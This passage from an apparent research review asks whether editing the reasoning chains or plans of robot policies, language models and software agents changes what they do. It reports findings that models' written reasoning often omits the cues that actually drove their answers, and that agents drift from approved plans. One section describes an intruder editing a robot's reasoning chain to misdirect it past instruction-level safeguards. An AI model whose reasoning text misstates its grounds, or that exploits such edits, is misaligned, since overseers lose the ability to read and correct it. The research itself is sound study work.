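A driving policy, Alpamayo 1.5, responded much better. In one example, it was turning left and the left-turn arrow was yellow, but it planned to drive on because the light for traffic going straight was green. When the researchers replaced its written reasoning with a version that mentioned the arrow, it planned to slow to a stop.

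Karnik and colleagues then automated the corrections. While a policy writes its chain, a second model estimates whether the finished chain will be correct and, if that looks unlikely, shifts the policy's choice of words. This raised the share of correct chains in Alpamayo from 75.9% to 90.0%, as judged by another AI model. On 300 difficult drives in a simulator, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%, but over all 888 drives the fall was too small to be significant. The same method raised the accuracy of DeepThinkVLA's statements about what it was holding from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the policy's success rate over 1,509 episodes went from 78.9% to 78.3%.

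A policy whose text matches its behaviour isn't necessarily easier to steer by editing that text. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared driving policies with and without changes to their reasoning chains. ORION had the highest correlational faithfulness, meaning that its unedited chains matched its driving best, but changing them had no real effect on how it drove. Alpamayo's chains matched less well but had higher causal faithfulness, because changing them strongly affected its driving. The size of that effect depended on how visually prominent the relevant things were.

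GraspVLA, a policy for picking things up, is at the other extreme. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment that paired its reasoning chains with instructions for different tasks. The policy followed the chain in 94.2% of trials and never followed the instruction. Policies thus differ in which text they follow, so developers have to test each one.

### Making the movement fit the text

Checking movements against the text before the robot carries them out can strengthen the link. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls the mismatch between a robot's written plan and the outcome of its actions a "faithfulness gap". Its method keeps the written plan fixed, compares several candidate movements, and selects one whose outcome fits the plan. Editing the plan should therefore affect the choice, if the policy proposes at least one movement that fits the edited version.

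Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, changed the training instead. They distinguish reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the policy chose its action. Their strict test for the second kind is to overwrite one step of the reasoning. If someone changes "lane keeping" to "turn right", the car must turn right, and the image must not be able to restore the original decision by another route.

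That test is impractical to use during training, so they rewarded a driving policy for consistency instead. A separate model checked whether the description in the policy's written reasoning fitted the picture, the justification fitted the description, the decision fitted the justification, and the path fitted both the decision and the justification. On German roads that it hadn't trained on, the policy passed all five checks in 61.4% of cases, compared with 43.4% for a policy rewarded only for accurate paths, but its paths were slightly less accurate.

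Foutter and colleagues stress that a policy could pass every check and still compute its path without using its written reasoning. To test whether their policy handled the unexpected better, they added hazards, such as a falling cyclist, to 66 pictures. Their policy responded properly in both text and path 7.6% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The difference is about two pictures, which is weak evidence that consistency training makes the text control the driving.

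### Who can write to the chain

If a policy follows its written reasoning, anyone who can change that reasoning can misdirect the robot. Trinh and colleagues treat repair and misuse as the same property, since the policy cannot verify whether an edit came from its operator. An intruder would need access to the software after the reasoning is written and before the movement is computed, but wouldn't need to touch the robot, alter its camera input or change the operator's instruction.

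Common safeguards include filtering instructions, asking the operator to confirm a command and having a person approve it. These all check the instruction, so they would miss a change to the reasoning chain. Someone who compared the robot's behaviour with the chain might also miss the change, because the behaviour could match the false text. They would have to compare the chain with the instruction to notice the problem.

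Developers can let people read the reasoning chain without letting them edit it. This removes one route for misuse, but it also stops operators from making the kind of correction that Zawalski and colleagues tested. Developers can instead let only authorised people edit the chain, in which case the protection depends on how good the access controls are. Trinh and colleagues measured what an edit can do once someone has access, but not how many real robots would allow such edits.

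The risk depends as much on the policy as on who can edit its reasoning. An intruder could do little by editing ORION's chain of reasoning, but for the same reason an operator couldn't correct the car that way.

### Reasoning that helps mainly during training

The chain is also slow to write. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) considered three explanations for why it helps. Learning to write chains might teach the policy to represent useful information, such as where objects are. The chains might give the policy easier things to learn on the way to a hard task. Or the extra tokens might simply give the policy more computation before it moves.

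Researchers tested why written reasoning helps robots by training policies in different ways. One method, called reasoning dropout, omits the reasoning from a random share of the training examples, so the policy learns to move with or without it. On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, a policy trained this way succeeded 89.4% of the time without writing anything, compared with 90.8% for a policy that always wrote out its reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler tokens lowered success by an average of 3.8 points compared with an ordinary policy, which suggests that the benefit doesn't come from extra computation. Most of it seems to come from learning to write the reasoning.

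On a real robot with more varied tasks, writing the chain still improved performance. When the policy trained with dropout skipped the chain, it picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle more often. But policies that skipped the chain ran about three times as fast.

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) applied reasoning dropout on a much larger scale, with 978,743 recordings. The resulting policy, ERVLA, moves without writing a chain and succeeded in 86.9% of LIBERO-Plus episodes, compared with 70.8% for the same design trained without chains. The paper argues that a chain works better as a training signal than as text the robot has to write each time, because any mistake in the text carries over into the movement. Policies that generate movements as tokens after the text eventually performed worse as the researchers gave them more chain data.

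This is a drawback for anyone who wants to edit a robot's reasoning. The policy has learned from explanations, but when it runs without a chain, there is nothing to edit. Developers could have it write a separate chain for people to read, but its movements wouldn't depend on that chain, so editing the chain wouldn't change them.

A policy trained with reasoning dropout can still write a chain when users ask for one, so an operator might let the robot run quickly without a chain and request one only when something looked wrong. Editing that chain might not work, because the policy has also learned to act without the text. But a policy that doesn't need its chain may still respond to it. DeepThinkVLA did no worse when Karnik and colleagues removed its chain, but when Trinh and colleagues gave it the wrong instruction, a correct chain often brought it back to the right task.

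## Editing the checklists and reasoning steps of language models

Robotics took the reasoning chain from language models, where researchers have been finding faults in it since 2023. That year, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions that favoured a particular answer. The models' answers followed the bias, but their written reasoning gave other grounds and didn't mention it, according to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). When Lanham and colleagues removed a model's reasoning, more than 60% of its answers to algebra problems changed, but fewer than 10% did on three sets of school science questions. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues planted hints in exam questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young,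 2026).

Other models do better. Young gave 12 open models the same kinds of hint and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mention such cues much more often than other models do. The rates also depend on how researchers classify the answers. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. But all these figures measure whether the text leaves something out, and a person who wants to edit the text needs to know whether the answer will follow the edit.

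### A rule that fixes the right result

Free-form reasoning makes this hard to test, because it's often unclear what answer should follow from an edited paragraph. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, avoided the problem by choosing tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate text into a decision. Every edit then has exactly one correct result. They used four benchmarks:

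- In RiceChem, the model marks six to eight statements about a student's chemistry answer as true or false, and the grade is the number marked true.
- In AVeriTeC, it answers yes-or-no questions about a claim, and those answers determine whether the verdict is "supported" or "refuted".
- In TabFact, it writes a query that checks a statement against a table, and running the query gives true or false.
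- In CRUXEval, it lists the values of a short program's variables line by line, and these determine the program's output.

Developers already build systems like this so that, for example, a teacher can correct one line of a rubric and get a new grade.

Let m be the checklist (or query, or list of values) that the model wrote, and y its decision. C(m) is the decision that the rule gives for m. After an edit, the checklist is m* and the model's new decision is y*. Somov and colleagues calculate two scores over N cases:

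F_ID = (1/N) Σ 1[C(m) = y]

F_Strong = (1/N) Σ 1[C(m) = y and C(m*) = y*]

The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. F_ID is the share of cases in which the model's decision matches its own unedited checklist, a form of correlational faithfulness. F_Strong also requires the decision made after an edit to match the edited checklist. If a model matches its own checklist in eight cases out of ten and follows the edit in five of those eight, F_ID is 0.8, F_Strong is 0.5, and the gap is 30 points. Neither score depends on whether the decision is correct.

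In one grading example, a student explained why removing each further electron from a silicon atom takes more energy. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model marked seven of the eight checklist statements true and gave a grade of 7. The researchers changed one mark, on whether the student "correctly explains relationship of potential energy to ionization energy", from true to false. They then gave the model the same question and student answer, followed by the start of its own reply with the edited checklist. This reply ended at the words "Final grade", leaving only the number to fill in. The model wrote 6, which is what the rule gives, so this case counts towards both scores. If it had written 7 again, the case would have counted towards F_ID only.

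The student's answer still deserved a 7, because the original checklist matched the reference marking. The model could follow the edit only by giving a grade that the answer didn't support.

### What the 12 models did

Somov and colleagues tested 12 open models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 families, with between 1.7 and 235 billion parameters. They used open models because most companies don't let outsiders insert text into the middle of a model's reply. They switched off Qwen's extended reasoning to keep the comparison fair. The figures below are averages of their published results over the 12 models.

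| Benchmark | Matches before the edit (F_ID) | Matches after the edit | Both (F_Strong) | Gap in points | Share of initial matches lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 18 | 28% |
| AVeriTeC | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 24 | 35% |
| TabFact | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 7 | 25% |
| CRUXEval | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 24 | 51% |

Somov and colleagues put the average gap at about 18 to 23 points on the three benchmarks other than TabFact. The small gap on TabFact is misleading because the models' decisions matched their own queries only 29% of the time before the edits, which left little room for a drop, and that rate still fell by a quarter. On AVeriTeC, the score of 0.55 after edits is only slightly better than the 0.5 or so that a model would get by choosing between the two verdicts at random.

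The largest model, Qwen3-235B, had the largest drop. On CRUXEval, its F_ID was 0.74, the best of the 12, but its F_Strong was 0.16. One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen. A program adds one to its input and doubles the result, so for an input of 3, the list of values has y = 4 and the output is 8. The researchers change the list to y = 7, which should give 14, but a model that reads code well can ignore the list and work out 8 from the program. Among the Qwen models, the drop on this benchmark grew from 13 points for the smallest to 58 for the largest, though not with every increase in size.

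On the grading task RiceChem, by contrast, where the grade is just a count of the marks, the three largest models had gaps of only 6 to 13 points. Somov and colleagues suggest that models depend on the intermediate text mainly when they can't get the answer more easily from the original question. The AVeriTeC results fit this too. The models reached the right verdict 82% of the time on average without a checklist, so they had little need for one. Similarly, in the robot experiments, swapping object names in the chain did the most harm when the picture didn't determine the goal.

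When the model's checklist was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one, and when it was right, as in the silicon example, they put in an error. Models followed the errors more reliably than the corrections. The difference was clearest on RiceChem and TabFact and smallest on AVeriTeC. So the edits that people would most want to make worked less well. However, the corrections all come from cases the model had got wrong, which are presumably harder, and this could account for some of the difference.

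### Stronger prompts, a tool and further training

Somov and colleagues tried three ways to make models follow edits. The simplest was to tell the model that someone might have altered the checklist and that it should trust the checklist over the original material. In a more forceful version, they called the checklist "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and told the model to follow it even against common sense.

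They also tried preference training on two 8-billion-parameter models. Each training example contained an edited checklist and two replies, one that followed the edit and one that kept the old decision. The method, direct preference optimization, minimizes

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(follow) / π(keep)) − log(π₀(follow) / π₀(keep)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model gives a reply, π₀ is the same probability before training, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as training increases the model's preference for the reply that follows the edit. The constant β limits how far the model drifts from its earlier behaviour. The F_Strong scores were as follows.

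| Model and benchmark | Ordinary prompt | Most forceful prompt | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B, RiceChem | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-3 8B, AVeriTeC | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-3 8B, TabFact | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Qwen-3 8B, CRUXEval | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, RiceChem | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, AVeriTeC | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, TabFact | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
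| Llama-3.1 8B, CRUXEval | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

Somov and colleagues conclude that prompts helped little and unevenly, which describes these two models well, but the results for all 12 are more varied. On AVeriTeC, the most forceful prompt raised Qwen-3 32B from 0.50 to 0.76 but lowered Qwen3-235B from 0.10 to 0.01. Qwen3-235B's accuracy also fell to zero, and since there are only two possible verdicts, it had probably stopped answering in the required format. On average, the prompt added about six points on AVeriTeC and three on RiceChem.

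Preference training helped more, but much of the gain came from Qwen on the grading task. Llama's improvement on CRUXEval varied so much between three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.14, that it may not be real. On AVeriTeC, training raised Qwen's accuracy from 0.63 to 0.92 and its F_ID from 0.72 to 0.93, but F_Strong slipped from 0.31 to 0.29, so the gap between the two F scores grew from 41 points to 64. Qwen's decisions matched its checklists better, but it was no easier to correct by editing them. Judging a system by how well its explanations match its decisions can miss this problem.

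Handing the last step to a tool worked best. The model still filled in the checklist, but then copied its entries into a request to a small program, which applied the rule and returned the decision. Somov and colleagues tested eight models this way, and in most cases the gap fell below three points. On AVeriTeC, where the gap had been as high as 63 points in this test (a larger starting gap than in their main results), it fell to three or less for every model. A few small models still had trouble copying the list, and Gemma-2 2B kept a gap of 26 points on RiceChem.

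Somov and colleagues take this as evidence that much of the original gap came from difficulty in applying the rule. That's plausible for grading, where models often miscounted their own unedited marks, but less convincing for CRUXEval, where the researchers themselves say that capable models bypass the list of values. The tool also changes what the experiment measures, because the program now makes the decision and the model only has to copy a list correctly. Like the classical planners described at the start, the system follows an edit because its developers built it to use whatever the list contains.

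When nobody edited anything, the tool lowered average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.28 on TabFact, from 0.40 to 0.30 on CRUXEval and from 0.59 to 0.50 on AVeriTeC, and barely changed it on RiceChem. A model working alone can sometimes reach the right answer despite a mistake in its checklist, but when a program applies the rule, the mistake directly affects the decision.

### Models that repair their own reasoning

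Ignoring a false checklist could also count as good judgement. The correct answer for the program above is 8, whatever someone has typed into the list of values. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) treated this kind of resistance as a strength and measured how strongly models show it.

They tested nine open models that write long reasoning chains. They began with 600 mathematics problems that all the models could solve, and stopped each model's own chain at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. At each point they made one of seven changes. Two of these, adding a correct step from another model and paraphrasing the chain so far, were harmless. The other five inserted random characters, a passage from Wikipedia, a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or the start of an argument about something else.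 The model then continued from the altered text eight times. They counted it as robust on that problem if at least five of the eight attempts reached the right answer.

One problem asks for a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times its original value when a 5 is placed in front of it. The answer is 64. The researchers inserted a false claim that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. The model's next words were "Wait, no, that's not quite right", and it went back to the equation in the problem.

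Most models recovered almost every time. With changes made 30% of the way through, QwQ-32B was robust in 99.3% of cases, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in 94.0%, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in 65.3%. The two strongest models stayed more than 99% accurate even after five wrong steps separated by some of their own reasoning. Results on science and logic problems were similar.

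Recovery seems to depend on expressions of doubt. About 15% of the sentences in an unaltered chain express doubt about what came before. The share rose sharply after most of the changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. On the logic problems, the researchers also added the word "Wait" after the altered text. This raised robustness by 20.5 points after an early switch to an unrelated topic, but by less than one point after a wrong step, perhaps because the models were already catching such errors.

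Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. It preserved the content but removed the hesitations, and only about 8% of the sentences that followed expressed doubt. It lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. It shortened the chain by about 60% in three models but more than tripled its length in two others. In Vitenko's experiments, steering a small model away from doubt also shortened its chains and made it somewhat less accurate. A person who tidies up a model's reasoning while correcting it may therefore make the model less careful in the steps that follow.

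Repairing a wrong step also lengthened the chain of reasoning by 9% to 32% in eight of the nine models, and by 390% in the ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

### Resistance to good edits and bad ones

Von Recum and colleagues consider this behaviour a success, while Somov and colleagues consider it a failure. Which view is right depends on the edit. Suppose the delivery robot's reasoning includes "the lift takes 240 seconds", and someone accidentally changes 240 to 24 while trying to correct a typing error. A robot that has timed the lift many times should question the change. If the person changes the sentence to "the lift is out of order" because she has just seen the sign, the robot should accept it, even though nothing in its records supports it. If she writes "take the lift", she has made a choice, so there is no fact for the robot to check.

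A model that is both safe and easy to correct would have to tell good edits from bad ones. The experiments of von Recum and colleagues can't show whether current models do this. Every original chain led to the right answer, and every change was wrong, irrelevant or a matter of wording, so accepting an edit could not have improved the result. *Breaking the Chain* comes closer to testing this because it includes corrections, and models followed those less reliably than they followed bad edits. A full test would need to mix true and false edits on the same problems, because a model that resisted every edit would pass the robustness test and one that accepted every edit would pass the editing test.

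The studies also differ in what the model can do after the edit. Somov and colleagues had it give its decision immediately, so a model could disregard the edited checklist but not explain why. The models in the robustness test could keep writing, and often wrote objections to the edit. Someone who sees "Wait, the lift is slow" appear below her edit knows that it may not take effect and can respond, whereas an unchanged decision alone doesn't tell her why the edit failed.

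Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, treats both kinds of resistance as unfaithful. He reversed the first reasoning step of an agent built on GPT-4o, let the agent continue, and had another model judge whether the final answer had changed. The answer stayed essentially the same for 92% of general-knowledge questions, 96% of science questions and 20% of mathematics questions. In one case he made the agent start from the premise that humans don't cause climate change, and it still gave nearly the same answer.

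Khanzadeh calls this "reasoning theater", meaning that the text is for show. But he also reports that the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original position. In those cases the final answer may well follow from the completed chain, which includes a rejection of the planted premise. An unchanged answer shows that the edit failed, but not that the text had no influence. Testing for that influence would require editing the rejection as well and checking whether the answer then changed.

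Khanzadeh's numbers are weak evidence. He describes a set of 500 questions but bases his discussion on 30 reasoning traces, all from one agent. His mathematics result also seems to conflict with the robustness test, where models nearly always recovered from changes to mathematical reasoning. This may be because GPT-4o, unlike the models in that test, wasn't trained to write long chains of reasoning and check them.

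In one example from Lanham and colleagues, an older model accepted a mistake that it could have corrected by checking the question. The question said that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The researchers changed the second figure to 20% in the model's reasoning, but not in the question. The model then calculated 20% of 30% as 6%, which wasn't one of the options, so it chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. Averaged across different positions in the reasoning, such mistakes changed roughly half the answers to algebra problems but only about 7% of answers to the easiest science questions.

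Larger models were harder to influence even then. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies less on its reasoning when it can answer confidently without it. Results on addition problems supported this, since the reasoning mattered less for larger models and for easier sums. The same idea would also explain why Qwen3-235B was so hard to redirect on short programs.

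### Where in the chain an edit matters

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to find out which steps have the most influence. They put an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and measured the model's margin, which is how far its score for the right answer exceeds its score for the best alternative:

influence of a step = 100 × (margin with the original chain − margin with the altered chain) / |margin with the original chain|

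A value of 100 means the error eliminated the margin, and zero means it had no effect. Influence peaked about 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, for example at the fifth of six steps in school mathematics problems.

That seems to contradict the robustness test, in which early changes did more damage than late ones. The results may differ because the models that Ye and colleagues tested had to answer straight after the altered step, and a late step usually contains something close to the final result. When a model can keep writing, an early error can affect more of the steps that follow, whereas a late error may come after the model has already written most of the solution. So the best place for an edit probably depends on whether the model will continue reasoning or answer at once.

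The same task can also give opposite results in different models. On a set of logic puzzles, errors in the reasoning chain reduced Llama-3.1-8B's margin by 84% on average. For Gemma-2-9B, which solved 99% of the puzzles, errors increased the margin by about half, so editing its reasoning would apparently not have changed its answers. Ye and colleagues used only three models and 100 items per task, and included only items that the models had answered correctly.

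### Concepts that never reach the text

All these experiments infer the role of the text from the model's answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked inside five small open models instead. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into features that each tend to respond to one concept. (Unlike natural language autoencoders, they don't produce text.) For each question, they compared the features that were active when the model answered directly with those active when it answered after a reasoning chain. They then removed the shared features from the direct answer and measured the effect:

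Δp = P(answer) − P(answer without the shared features)

A large Δp means the answer depended on concepts that were also active after the chain. Removing a similar number of randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

Overlap hardly predicted this dependence. When overlap was above its median, Δp was also above its median only about 54% of the time. This is consistent with the claim in *Breaking the Chain* that a good match between the reasoning and the decision is weak evidence of what causes the decision.

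Wang and colleagues found that larger models in the same family are generally more faithful, whereas Lanham and colleagues found the opposite, but the two studies measured different things. Lanham and colleagues judged whether a chain mattered by whether the answer changed without it. Wang and colleagues excluded questions on which the answer changed, and tested whether the model relied on the same concepts with and without a chain. A large model could score well on their test by writing a sensible argument for an answer it could already produce, even if deleting or editing the argument would not change that answer.

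In case studies by Wang and colleagues, some of the shared concepts that mattered most to the answer never appeared in the written chain, so a person correcting the text would have found no sentence about them to change. This suggests a limit to what editing the text can change, but Wang and colleagues didn't edit any text, so their results don't measure how well edits work.

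## Software agents that show a plan for approval

When researchers edited a language model's checklist, the model had to follow the new version only in its next answer, and it often didn't. A software agent that shops online or repairs code may take dozens of actions after a person edits its plan, and any of those actions can depart from the plan.

In the usual arrangement, the person describes a task, the agent lists its steps, and the person edits or approves the list before the agent starts. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that works this way and can browse the web, write code and handle files. Its lead component, the orchestrator, uses a language model to write the plan in ordinary English. Each step has a title, some details and the name of the component that will carry it out. The person can rewrite the steps or comment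 on them, and the orchestrator then updates the plan. The agent starts only when the person accepts the plan.

Editing helps most when the person knows something the agent doesn't. In one of the paper's examples, the agent would look for a laptop charger on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells it. Changing one line of the plan is much less trouble than receiving the wrong charger.

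An accepted plan doesn't control the agent the way a classical planner's list controls a robot. Before each action, the orchestrator considers the task, the plan and everything that has happened so far. It judges whether the current step is finished and whether the plan needs to change, then writes the next instruction. The plan is only one of the texts that influence that instruction, along with web pages, error messages and the agent's own earlier notes. As these pile up, the plan becomes a smaller share of what the model reads. Training also gives a model habits, such as a usual way of fixing bugs, which may conflict with the plan.

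Small lapses also add up. If an agent has a 95% chance of keeping to an edited plan at each step, independently of the other steps, it will get through 20 steps without a departure only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

### Eight versions of a plan for fixing bugs

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely agents follow a plan that people give them. It used SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit code and run commands to fix reported bugs. SWE-agent's standard instructions contain a four-phase plan: navigate to the faulty code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch.

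The researchers ran SWE-agent with four models and eight versions of this plan, for a total of 21,120 runs. The main experiments used 497 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real reports from software projects. A program assigned each of the agent's actions to a phase, and it agreed almost perfectly with two researchers who labelled 320 actions by hand. Each run then received three scores between 0 and 1:

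- phase compliance = the share of the plan's phases that the agent carried out at all
- order compliance = the share of the plan's phases that first occurred in the right relative order
- phase fidelity = the number of phases in the plan, divided by that number plus any kinds of phase the agent added

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores. In one run, the agent tried to reproduce the bug before it had found the code, then patched and validated. Three of the four phases were in the right order, so order compliance was 0.75 and the overall score was 0.91. Another run went straight from navigation to a patch, skipping reproduction and validation, so it scored 0.5 for phases. Missing phases also count against order, so it scored 0.5 for order and 0.63 overall. The scores don't reflect why an agent departed from the plan.

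The models departed from the standard plan in different ways. Devstral-small, a small model that specialises in coding, consistently followed the four phases in order but also ran the project's existing tests, which the plan didn't mention. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction phase on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing to the plan but often left out phases or changed their order, and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least closely.

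Every model fixed fewer bugs when the researchers removed the plan. The loss was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which went through much the same phases without it. The loss was larger for the DeepSeek models, especially R1. Without the plan, these models mostly found the code, patched it and stopped. A plan can therefore help an agent that follows it only loosely.

Each model also fixed 11 to 34 bugs without the plan that it had failed to fix with the plan. Much of this was chance. When the researchers excluded bugs whose outcome varied between repeated runs, only 4 to 16 per model remained. In those cases, the standard plan had led the model to write a faulty test for the bug, and the model then kept failing that test. Liu and colleagues warn that a model may also have recalled the right patch from its training data.

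Two versions of the plan each left out one phase, either reproduction or validation. Liu and colleagues conclude that a poor plan does more harm than no plan, but the evidence is uneven. Leaving out validation hurt GPT-5 mini badly and DeepSeek-V3 only slightly. R1 did worst, but in 349 of its runs without the reproduction phase it wrote commands in a format that SWE-agent couldn't read. The same error appeared in 413 runs when the researchers only added a closing summary unrelated to fixing the bug. R1's losses may therefore come more from changes to its instructions than from the quality of the plan.

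In the version closest to a person's edit, the plan put patching the code before reproducing the bug. Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first. In the runs where it fixed the bug, its average order compliance was 0.75, the score for keeping the old order. Its overall score was still 0.84, so an agent can appear to comply well while ignoring the only change to its plan. DeepSeek-V3 often patched first, but it also tends to do that without a plan, so this is weak evidence that it followed the edit.

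Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less consistently when their plan left out the bug reproduction phase than when they had no plan, but they didn't stop entirely.

The researchers also tried repeating the standard plan every five steps, and all four models fixed more bugs. DeepSeek-V3's compliance rose to 0.85 in successful runs and 0.83 in unsuccessful ones, while the other models' compliance hardly changed. This partly supports the idea that a plan loses influence as the context grows. But three models improved without becoming more compliant, so the reminders may have helped mainly by returning the models to the task when they strayed.

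Small differences in results between versions of the plan mean little. When Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times, the outcome changed between runs for 96 to 210 of the 497 bugs, depending on the model. They also found that compliance was 13% lower on average on a harder benchmark that the models were less likely to have seen in training, but that comparison covered only 31 bugs.

### Plans that agents write for themselves

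The researchers gave SWE-agent its plan, whereas Magentic-UI writes its own plan for the user to approve. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents carry out plans they wrote themselves. The study ran three models on four benchmarks covering simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), bug fixing (SWE-bench Verified) and two kinds of web task (WebArena and Mind2Web).

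The model first wrote a plan. It then received the plan as text and worked in an ordinary loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again. Afterwards, a program called a verifier compared the plan with the record of actions. It removed any steps that didn't describe an action, then looked for an action to match each remaining step. A run passed only if the verifier could match every remaining step in the planned order, though the agent could take other actions in between.

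In one household task, the plan was to go to the countertop, take a mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. The agent visited two countertops before it picked up a mug, then followed the remaining steps in order, so the run passed. It would have failed if the agent had skipped the sink.

Most runs failed this test. Depending on the model, the agent kept to its plan in 22% to 27% of household tasks, 12% to 25% of bug fixes, 28% to 45% of Mind2Web tasks and 42% to 68% of WebArena tasks. (The paper's summary gives 22% to 45% for the first three benchmarks together, which doesn't match its own figures for bug fixing.)

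Agents followed longer plans less often. On household tasks, they kept to 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. One missed step fails the whole run, so some decline is inevitable. For DeepSeek-V4, the fall from 37% to 21% is about what a constant chance of missing each step would produce. The rates for the other two models fell more steeply, so those models seem to have become less reliable at each step as plans grew longer, perhaps because the tasks were also harder.

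These percentages are rough, because people disagree about what counts as keeping to a plan. Two annotators judged 100 of the household runs and gave the same verdict on 71. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.35. The verifier's kappa was 0.31 with one annotator and 0.34 with the other. Its agreement with the annotators was therefore about as high as their agreement with each other, which is a low standard.

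### Building the plan into the software

Oota and colleagues then made the software enforce the plan. The model declared one of four planning modes, and a fixed rule passed the task to a program built for that mode. A predefined plan is a list of steps that the agent can't change after starting. A sequential plan lets the agent revise the remaining steps after each result. A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals. In search mode, the agent carries out several competing plans and a judge model picks the best attempt. These are the success rates for DeepSeek-V4, in per cent.

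| Benchmark | No plan | Plan given as text | Predefined list, enforced | Model's chosen mode, enforced | Best single mode, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 72.1 | 91.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 41.5 | 44.2 |
| WebArena | 45.5 | 47.2 | 37.2 | 46.0 | 58.0 |
| Mind2Web | 5.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 5.7 |

The paper's headline result is a rise from 48.0% to 91.8% on ALFWorld, but the 91.8% comes from search mode, which tries up to four plans, each from a fresh start, and keeps the attempt that looks best. Extra attempts don't explain the whole advantage, because search also beat three separate runs without a plan, judged in the same way, by 12 to 38 points on this benchmark. But search mode depends on being able to start over, which an agent can't do after buying the wrong plane ticket, for example. The researchers also learned which mode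 was best only after trying them all, and when the models chose the mode themselves, they did no better than a rule that ignored the task.

The predefined column is the most relevant to a person who approves a list and expects the agent to follow it. Enforcing a fixed list helped on ALFWorld, made little difference on two benchmarks, and scored 10 points lower on WebArena than giving the plan as text. A rigid list can't adapt when a website differs from what the plan assumed.

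Enforcement doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes the list either. Within the limit of 24 actions, DeepSeek-V4 completed its whole predefined plan in 59% of household tasks. In sequential mode, where the agent can rewrite the remaining steps as it goes, it completed every planned step in every task, but those steps may not be the ones a person originally approved.

Oota and colleagues counted enforced runs as faithful by construction and didn't check them with the verifier. Nobody edited a plan in these experiments. Editing an enforced list should change the order of work, because the software reads the list, but a language model still has to turn each step into an action.

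### What people do with an editable plan

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), a study of 248 people recruited online, editing improved some plans and damaged others. Participants used an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a weak model by current standards, for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The assistant's plans for exchanging currency, paying a credit card and booking a television repair had flaws, while its plans for setting an alarm, booking flights and arranging a trip were correct. The researchers separately varied whether participants could edit the plan and whether they could check and correct each action during execution.

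The currency task needed two transactions, but the plan put both in one step. The software turned each step into a single action, so the second transaction never happened. No one succeeded without editing the plan, and 10% to 13% of those who could edit it succeeded. On the alarm task, where the plan was already right, the success rate was 75% to 82% with editing and 89% to 95% without. Across all six tasks, editing slightly lowered the average quality of the plans and had no consistent effect on the results.

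The flawed plans misled most people. Among participants who couldn't edit, 80% to 89% trusted the currency plan, which failed every time. Participants who could edit were no better overall at telling good plans from bad ones. One of them wrote that they "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". He and colleagues count trust in any flawed plan as misplaced. That is clearly right for the currency plan but harsh on people who trusted the credit card plan, which produced the right result more than 70% of the time without edits.

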